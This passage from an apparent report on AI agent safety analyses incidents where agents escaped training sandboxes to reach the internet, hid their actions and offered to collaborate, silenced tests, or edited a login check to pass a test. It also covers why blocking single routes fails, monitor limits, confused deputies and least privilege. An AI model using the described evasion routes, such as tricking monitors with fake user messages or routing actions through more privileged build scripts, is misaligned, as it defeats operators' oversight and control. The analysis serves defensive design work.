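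A month later, on 20 September, another agent got online during a training task that involved searching. It sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in how the training environment looked up internet addresses. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes after that, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). If the alert fell under August's 30-minute rule, staff far exceeded the limit. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

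OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November. Each job runs inside three barriers: a sandbox, a virtual machine that separates it from the computer underneath, and controls at the edge of the network that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, lists what such tests found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is better for OpenAI to find these holes than for an agent in training to find them, but they also show that the barriers were still incomplete after the first round of repairs.

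OpenAI's central system, Control Room, can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The delay occurs because the servers briefly cache a job's permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If Control Room fails, frontier research jobs stop producing output.

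The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order to stop, so a faster halt would have saved little time in September if people were still deciding what to do. OpenAI has also automated that decision for one type of breach, so the system now stops the job when monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet. Detection still takes up to 15 minutes, so this would have ended September's job in about 16 minutes instead of 150, though an agent can do a lot in 16 minutes.

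These measures apply to research. Once OpenAI's employees start using a new model for their work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack and source code, and OpenAI relies more on the model's training, monitoring and reviewers like the one in Codex. A customer's agent is in much the same position, so the strictest of the new controls don't directly protect customers.

### Comparing the cases

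| Case | Absent | Present but failed | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | A gate on submitting forms | The model's own judgement | The tip stayed in the site's records, marked as spam |
| AISI's cyber test | A stated scope, limits on outside connections, live monitoring | The model's own judgement | A maintainer's refusal, then a network alert |
| Anthropic's cyber exercises | Network isolation, a stated scope, filters against hacking | The model's own judgement, except in one run | In that run, the model stopped |
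| OpenAI, July | Monitoring of every run with tools | Isolation from the internet and between agents | Little at first, as the attack lasted six days |
| OpenAI, September | An automatic stop | Isolation from the internet | Monitoring, then a manual halt |

Two of the incidents ended without serious harm because of third parties' safeguards. Neither the police website's operators nor the software maintainer had agreed to take part in a test, and the organisation running the test could not control how careful they were.

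In the three cases where the internet was open, an ordinary limit on outside connections would have prevented the harm whatever the model believed. Anthropic makes the same point about its cyber exercises. Two of them also lacked a stated scope, which would have taken one sentence to add. A stated scope would have been weaker protection than a connection limit, since Mythos 5 discounted strong evidence that its targets were real, and Summer Yue's inbox agent went ahead despite a clear instruction. OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier, so their case is better evidence of how much isolation a capable agent can overcome.

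Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents in its four incidents. But in AISI's test, which Anthropic's assessment did not include, an agent running the same Mythos 5 model disguised what it had done and left public messages offering to collaborate. Later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. A monitor designed for agents that overreach openly and alone would have suited Anthropic's four incidents but not AISI's test.

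### Why these cases give no rate

All of these incidents became public because something went wrong and somebody noticed. The public record therefore leaves out agents that stopped when they met a restriction, which makes overreach look more common than it is, and agents that got past one unnoticed, which makes it look rarer. Nobody knows which omission has the larger effect.

AISI did publish its total number of runs, and agents overstepped in 10 of the 122 (8 per cent). Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent), and the other five models in none of their 44. The runs weren't independent, because some agents built on what an earlier one had left behind. Most of the 19 actions trace back to one agent's sustained effort. With a different first run, the total might have been much lower.

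Anthropic's rates depend even more on which runs are counted. The three incidents from its first search involved six of about 141,000 runs, or one in 23,500. In a simulated exercise that recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent. Neither the search nor the simulation shows how likely a customer's agent is to do something similar, because most of the 141,000 runs probably never presented such a situation and the simulation always did.

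The most serious cases also came from unusual work, where the agents had instructions to hack something, often with the usual filters switched off. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But the milder cases in its October review came from ordinary tasks such as searching the web and filling in forms, so agents also work around restrictions outside hacking exercises.

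## Why closing single routes does not bind a capable planner

When a gate blocks one way of reaching a result, the agent still has its reason to pursue that result and usually has other ways to reach it. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a site where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explained problems in AI alignment, predicts that the agent will switch to the best remaining option, which will often closely resemble the blocked one.

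In the article's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. It tells jokes and takes out people's rubbish until it becomes clever enough to consider giving them heroin. The programmers add a penalty for heroin, and the AI considers cocaine instead. They penalise the other prohibited drugs, and it thinks about inventing one that isn't on the list. After several more fixes, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

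Those penalties change the AI's goal, whereas a gate blocks actions from outside without changing it. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* extends the argument to restrictions. The banned behaviour probably scored well by the AI's own measure, so the AI will often pick the closest alternative that is still allowed.

Suppose an agent told to "clean up old branches" scores each option by how well it serves the task. The scores are invented for illustration.

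| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| Delete the server's old branches with `git push` | 10 |
| Delete them through the code host's web service | 9 |
| Delete them from a script | 8 |
| Ask whether "old branches" includes shared ones | 6 |

If *B* is the set of blocked options and *v* is the score, the agent chooses

argmax *v*(*x*) over all *x* ∉ *B*.

Blocking `git push` lowers the agent's best score from 10 to 9, but the team still loses its branches because the agent deletes them another way. The agent asks the user only if the operator blocks all three ways of deleting them, or if something lowers all three scores at once.

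### When the argument applies

Arbital gives three preconditions:

- The agent searches for actions that lead to a result, so a search blocked at one action can arrive at a similar one.
- The domain is too rich for anyone to list all the similar actions. In noughts and crosses, somebody could check every square for one that works like the centre, but nobody can do that for the real world.
- The agent has no exact definition of what people value. A chess program doesn't need endless patches, because it has an exact definition of winning.

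An agent that accepts a refusal in good faith may not meet the first precondition. If it treats the refusal as ruling out the result rather than just the blocked route, as OpenAI instructs Codex to do through its harness after a denial, it stops looking for other ways to reach that result.

Even an agent acting in good faith can misjudge how far a refusal extends. "Permission denied" could mean that the result is forbidden, or only that a credential has expired. An agent that assumes the credential has expired will try another route, as it should after an ordinary fault, and its tool calls will look just like evasion. Naming the forbidden result helps, but people can disagree about what counts as the same result. An agent told not to delete a branch might think it acceptable to rename the branch or overwrite its contents.

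Whether the second precondition holds depends on the agent's tools. A coding agent with a shell works in a very rich domain, while a refunds agent with three narrow tools works in one closer to noughts and crosses. The refunds agent's operator may be able to check every kind of call it can make, in which case blocking single routes can work.

A commenter on the Arbital article accepted the reasoning but doubted it would matter much, because sensible designers would not build a system that maximises a goal minus a list of bad methods. Today's language-model agents don't maximise an explicit goal, which supports the commenter. But an agent that keeps working on a task while a gate blocks a list of forbidden commands is fairly close to that design.

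Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, gives an example of a patch that left other routes open. Zabolotnii built a gate for coding agents that was meant, among other things, to refer a change to a person if it silenced a test. The gate missed seven of 24 constructed ways to silence a test. After Zabolotnii repaired it with general rules, it caught all 24. OpenAI's Codex then wrote new cases, knowing the policy and a public description of the checks but not the gate's code or the earlier cases. Eight more ways of silencing tests got through, including renaming a group of tests so that the testing program skips it.

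No agent was pursuing a goal in that experiment, and Codex wrote its cases without feedback from refusals. The count therefore measures gaps in one gate, not how often agents use them. Still, general rules written after seven failures left neighbouring routes open.

Zabolotnii also describes a reported incident with an open-source agent that improves its own skills between tasks. The agent found an interface that bypassed the rules of its task environment and used it despite an explicit instruction not to. An agent that keeps its skills between tasks has to find an open route only once. This one saved the bypass for reuse, and later rounds of self-improvement optimised it further.

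Arbital recommends confining the AI to a list of approved strategies instead of removing bad ones from all those it can generate. Saltzer and Schroeder gave much the same advice for permissions. But even a list of approved actions can fail if the gate checks each action separately.

### A rule with two states

Suppose a company lets its agent read confidential files and also send email to outsiders. Each action is acceptable alone, but together they can leak a salary list. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives a rule that bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The company's version has two states. The agent starts in "clear", and reading a confidential file moves it to the second state, where it can't email outsiders.

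| State | Agent reads a confidential file | Agent emails an outsider | Any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Allow, and change to "restricted" | Allow | Allow |
| Restricted | Allow | Block | Allow |

An agent preparing a pay review might take these steps:

1. It emails an outside recruiter to ask about typical salaries. The state is clear, so the gate allows this.
2. It opens the company's salary file. The gate allows this and changes the state to restricted.
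3. It emails a summary to a manager inside the company, which the gate also allows.
4. It emails the recruiter to say thank you. The gate blocks this, although the message contains nothing confidential.

The gate needs only one bit of memory, but that bit has to last as long as the agent could use or pass on the information. Closing the file or withdrawing the agent's permission to read it doesn't remove the salaries from the agent's context, and a compaction summary may repeat them. The agent could also give them to a sub-agent or save them in a note for a later session.

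Parkinson and colleagues deal with some of this by attaching the history to the session. Sub-agents inherit it, and the agent can't clear it by requesting a new session, because the issuer creates sessions only when an owner starts a task. The method assumes that the harness discards the session's context, memory and caches when the session ends. It can't track data that the agent passes to an unrelated user or program. If the agent put the salaries in a shared spreadsheet, a colleague's agent in the clear state could read and email them. To prevent this, the company would have to label the spreadsheet as confidential too.

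The rule also depends on what counts as emailing an outsider. Schneider warns that whoever writes such a rule must identify every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. The agent could put the salaries in a calendar invitation to an outside guest, or in a web address it then opens. A gate that keeps a history can catch a harmful combination of actions, but someone still has to list the actions.

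### What a monitor of past steps can enforce

Monitors of this type observe a program's steps and stop it when its next step would break the policy. Schneider proved that any such monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are policies where every violation happens at a definite point and cannot be repaired afterwards.

Let *Γ* be the set of acceptable runs, *σ* a run, *σ*[..*i*] its first *i* steps and *τ* any continuation. *Γ* is a safety property if, for every *σ*,

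*σ* ∉ *Γ* ⇒ ∃*i* ∀*τ*: *σ*[..*i*]*τ* ∉ *Γ*.

The email rule meets this condition because, once the agent has read the salary file and emailed an outsider, no later step can make the run acceptable.

A requirement that something must eventually happen is not a safety property, because a run never reaches a point where it has definitely broken the requirement. Suppose a security agent that isolates a computer must also tell the computer's user. However long the agent has waited, it might still do so at the next step. A monitor could block every other action until the agent sends the message, but the agent could just stop. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. A monitor can enforce a deadline counted in steps by stopping the agent before it takes one too many, but it can't enforce a deadline in seconds because it can't stop time from passing.

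Preventing all leaks of information is also outside the class, for a different reason. Whether the thank-you message reveals a salary depends on whether the agent would have written something else if the salary had been different, so a monitor would have to compare the actual run with runs that never happened. A monitor can only enforce a stricter policy that rules out leaks along with some harmless actions, which is why the two-state rule blocks the thank-you message.

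The positive half of the result holds only if the monitor receives every relevant step, the program cannot tamper with the monitor, and the monitor can stop the program in time. The monitor also has only finite memory, although Schneider did not expect this to matter for practical policies.

The negative half applies only to monitors that rely on past steps and respond by stopping the program. CaMeLoT falls outside this class because it checks every path through a plan before the agent runs it. A monitor that can insert or suppress steps can also enforce more. For example, the harness could itself tell the user about the isolated computer. An action classifier can guess whether a message reveals a salary and may let the harmless one through, but it cannot guarantee that its guess is right.

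### Gaining a right through permitted commands

An agent might also use its existing permissions to obtain new ones. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this with an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. Commands check for certain rights and, if those rights are present, change cells or create and destroy subjects and objects.

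The safety question is whether any sequence of permitted commands could put a particular right into a cell that lacked it. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, give an example in which Alice owns a file but nobody has the right to read it. One command lets a subject that owns a file and can read it grant the reading right to someone else. No sequence of commands can give anyone that right, because granting it requires a subject that already has it. If owners could also grant the right to themselves, Alice could obtain it in one step.

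Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system of this form. Some systems may still leak no rights, and it may still be possible to prove a particular system safe. They also gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one basic change, though they admitted such systems are not very realistic. Tripunitara and Li later corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, but its main result stands.

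The difficulty comes partly from unlimited creation. If nobody can create subjects or objects, the matrix has a fixed size and a finite number of possible states. With *m* subjects, *n* objects and *k* kinds of right, there are

2^(*m* × *n* × *k*)

of them. Three subjects, four objects and three kinds of right give 2³⁶, or about 69 billion states. That is a lot, but a computer could in principle search them all.

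An agent that can create sub-agents, scheduled jobs and access keys is closer to the general case. Its operator can make the question easier to answer by forbidding the agent to create credentials, or by requiring delegated authority to shrink at each handover. Progent's solver avoids the problem because it only compares one policy with the next and doesn't predict everything that permitted calls might lead to.

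Comparing permissions at the start and end of a run can miss a right that a subject gained in between. In another example from Harrison and colleagues, one subject reads a file through a second subject that has the right to read it. The command that allows this gives the first subject the right and immediately removes it, so the access matrix looks the same before and after.

### The confused deputy

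Sometimes an agent can get a forbidden result without acquiring any new permission. Norm Hardy described the classic case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, had permission to write to a system folder to record usage statistics. The same folder held the company's billing records. A user with no permission to write there asked the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file. The compiler did so with its own permission and destroyed the records.

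This can happen when:

- the deputy, here the compiler, has authority that the requester lacks;
- the requester can choose what the deputy acts on;
- the deputy uses its own authority without checking whether the requester has any.

Hardy proposed that the requester pass the deputy a permission along with the file's name. The compiler would then have tried to save the output with the user's permission and failed.

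A coding agent may have access to many such deputies. Suppose its own credential can't delete remote branches, but the agent can edit a build script that the team's build server runs with a more powerful credential. The agent can then delete a branch by adding the command to the script. It may do this without intending to evade the restriction, since editing build scripts is a normal part of its work. The operator could require a person to review changes to build scripts, or give the build server a credential that can't delete branches.

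### What repeated attempts add up to

A gate with a moderate miss rate can provide much less protection if the agent keeps trying. Anthropic's classifier missed 17 per cent of real overreaching actions. If each attempt at a forbidden result had that chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds would be

1 − (1 − 0.17)ⁿ = 1 − 0.83ⁿ.

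The independent column below uses this formula. The clustered column assumes, for illustration, that a fifth of forbidden results are hard for the classifier to recognise. The classifier misses 65 per cent of attempts at those results and 5 per cent of attempts at the rest, so its average miss rate is still 17 per cent.

| Attempts at one result | Independent misses | Clustered misses |
|---|---|---|
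| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 43% | 31% |
| 5 | 61% | 38% |

With clustering, the first few refusals suggest that the classifier recognises the result, so further attempts are less likely to succeed. If its verdict on a result never changed, the figure would stay at 17 per cent however often the agent tried. But Yang and colleagues found that Claude Code's classifier changed some of its verdicts when they gave it the same actions again.

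Several checks can miss the same cases because they depend on the same information. On cases Codex wrote, Zabolotnii compared a gate that blocks a change if any detector raises an alarm with one that adds up weighted risk scores. When the second gate used the best weights, both let through the same 35 of the 79 changes they should have stopped. Both gates used the same detectors, so neither could respond to something that no detector had picked up.

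Learning from refusals has the opposite effect. In an invented example, an agent whose chance of success rose from 17 per cent on its first attempt to 30 on its second and 50 on its third would succeed within three attempts 71 per cent of the time. A small change can greatly alter a model's decision. Zabolotnii cites a METR test of a monitor that scored actions for risk and paused any that scored 3 or more out of 10. A fake message from the user cut one harmful action's average score from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs, the score fell below 3, so the monitor did not pause the action. An agent that found such a trick could use it again.

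Agents that share information can pool their attempts, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, so a per-agent limit on refusals doesn't limit the group. A single agent can also easily avoid a limit on consecutive refusals by accident, because it may make permitted calls between refused ones. A harness that counted refusals by intended result would be harder to get past, but it would have to detect when different calls have the same purpose.

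### Limits that don't depend on the agent's reasoning

The best response to all these problems is to remove the ability itself, because even a better planner can't find a route that doesn't exist. Noyan argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however well it reasons or evades detection. Similarly, an agent on a computer with no network connection can't send a file anywhere.

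A limit works no matter how well an agent plans if the limit covers everything the agent can cause, directly or through other programs. Reasoning can't help the agent take an action that it has no way to bring about. But the operator usually has a list only of the actions it has granted, and the agent may be able to bring about others. A capable planner has an advantage with these other actions, because it can find routes to them that the operator doesn't know about.

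*E* is most often larger than *G* because of indirect access. Parkinson and colleagues list credentials stored inside tools, tokens kept by the servers that run those tools, and confused deputies. OpenAI's agents got online in July through a shared service that their sandboxes could reach. To be sure that an agent has no network access, an operator has to check the connections of every service the agent can use.

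A mistaken grant defeats the limit more simply, because the agent then has the credential. Noyan notes that an attacker could wait for a task from a highly privileged user, whose agent would receive the broadest permissions. A ban on dangerous pairs of permissions would still apply, regardless of who gave the task. But Noyan suggests applying the ban only after the agent has used one permission of the pair, to avoid blocking legitimate work. In that case, the agent holds both permissions, and the limit depends on a monitor that the agent might get around.

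The last difficulty is harm that needs only the permissions the task requires. Shi and colleagues say Progent can't prevent this. Their example is an attacker who tricks a shopping agent into preferring the attacker's product among several valid options. Progent also can't stop attacks on the text an agent writes, since it checks only tool calls.

An agent can overreach through permitted actions even without an attacker. When Claude Code fixed a failing test by changing the login check to let everyone in, it needed only permission to edit the project's code, and any agent would need that same permission to repair the login check. In Zabolotnii's medical example, an agent prepares a prescription from an out-of-date list of the patient's medicines. Every tool call is permitted, but the prescription may be dangerous. Withholding a credential can't prevent such errors without also preventing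 the work, so someone has to check the content. Zabolotnii would have the agent refresh the list and then get a clinician's approval.

### Limiting autonomy as well

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes least privilege for agents as restricting their capabilities to the minimum for the current task, and adjusting it as the task changes. Surapani and colleagues apply the principle at several levels. An operator can limit which tools are available to the model, when it uses them, with what arguments, and how much of their output it receives. The salary agent, for example, might receive only the average pay for each department, and could then write to the recruiter without having access to any individual's pay.

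In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that companies also need to limit what agents can do through one another. In one example, a finance agent can make wire transfers and write to an approval queue. An engineering agent reads that queue and can open the list of files in a software release, which an approval in the queue can unlock. Each agent's permissions look reasonable alone, but the finance agent can influence what happens in engineering through the queue.

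Parisel measures how far apart two actions are in a company's structure:

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1).

*D* is the depth, in the organisation chart, of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. Finance and engineering are both part of operations, which is at depth 1. *F* is 1.75, so *d* = 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.22. Two resources within finance, which is at depth 2, would be a quarter as far apart.

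One agent can influence another if it writes something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel draws a link between them if the distance between their relevant actions reaches a threshold set by the company. Each agent's effective autonomy then includes the actions of every agent it can reach through these links. A system satisfies least autonomy if:

- no agent's effective autonomy contains two actions farther apart than a set limit;
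- the company has explicitly approved every link;
- no linked agents can combine an approval with the access it unlocks, or connect areas that the company wants to keep separate.

Parisel's method could expose routes that a review of individual permissions would miss, including some confused deputies. It is deliberately cautious, because a link shows only that influence is possible, not that information has passed or that either agent would misuse it. Parisel applies the method to an invented company but doesn't test it on real agents. The method checks the design, so something else has to enforce the limits while the agents work.

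### What the restrictions cost

Surapani and colleagues argue that researchers should judge least-privilege systems by wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they stop. Some of these drawbacks are known.

| Restriction | Cost in useful work |
|---|---|
| Block one command | Legitimate uses of that command |
| No outside email after reading a confidential file | Harmless email for the rest of the session |
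| No network connection | In Singh and Srinivasa's test, 12 of 24 harmless runs failed |
| Permissions predicted from each task | In Noyan's test, 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed |
| Forbidden pairs removed in advance | In Noyan's dataset, 6–31% of legitimate tasks in three departments |
| Fewer links between agents | Not measured; people have to approve links or pass on the work themselves |

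The percentages come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the restrictions. Some of their drawbacks are hard to avoid. For example, starting a new session won't help an agent that needs the confidential file again to write its email. Parkinson and colleagues would require either that the owner approve an exception or that a trusted process remove the sensitive details and pass the rest to a separate session. Refusals can also do harm. Zabolotnii warns that a gate that blocks whenever a check fails could delay medical care.

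Removing an ability disrupts legitimate work more when the agent needs that ability often. Few coding tasks require deleting shared branches, so an operator can withhold that permission with little disruption and grant exceptions on request. But almost every coding task requires editing code, so the operator has to leave that permission in place and rely on tests and review to catch harmful edits, such as one that makes a login check accept everyone.
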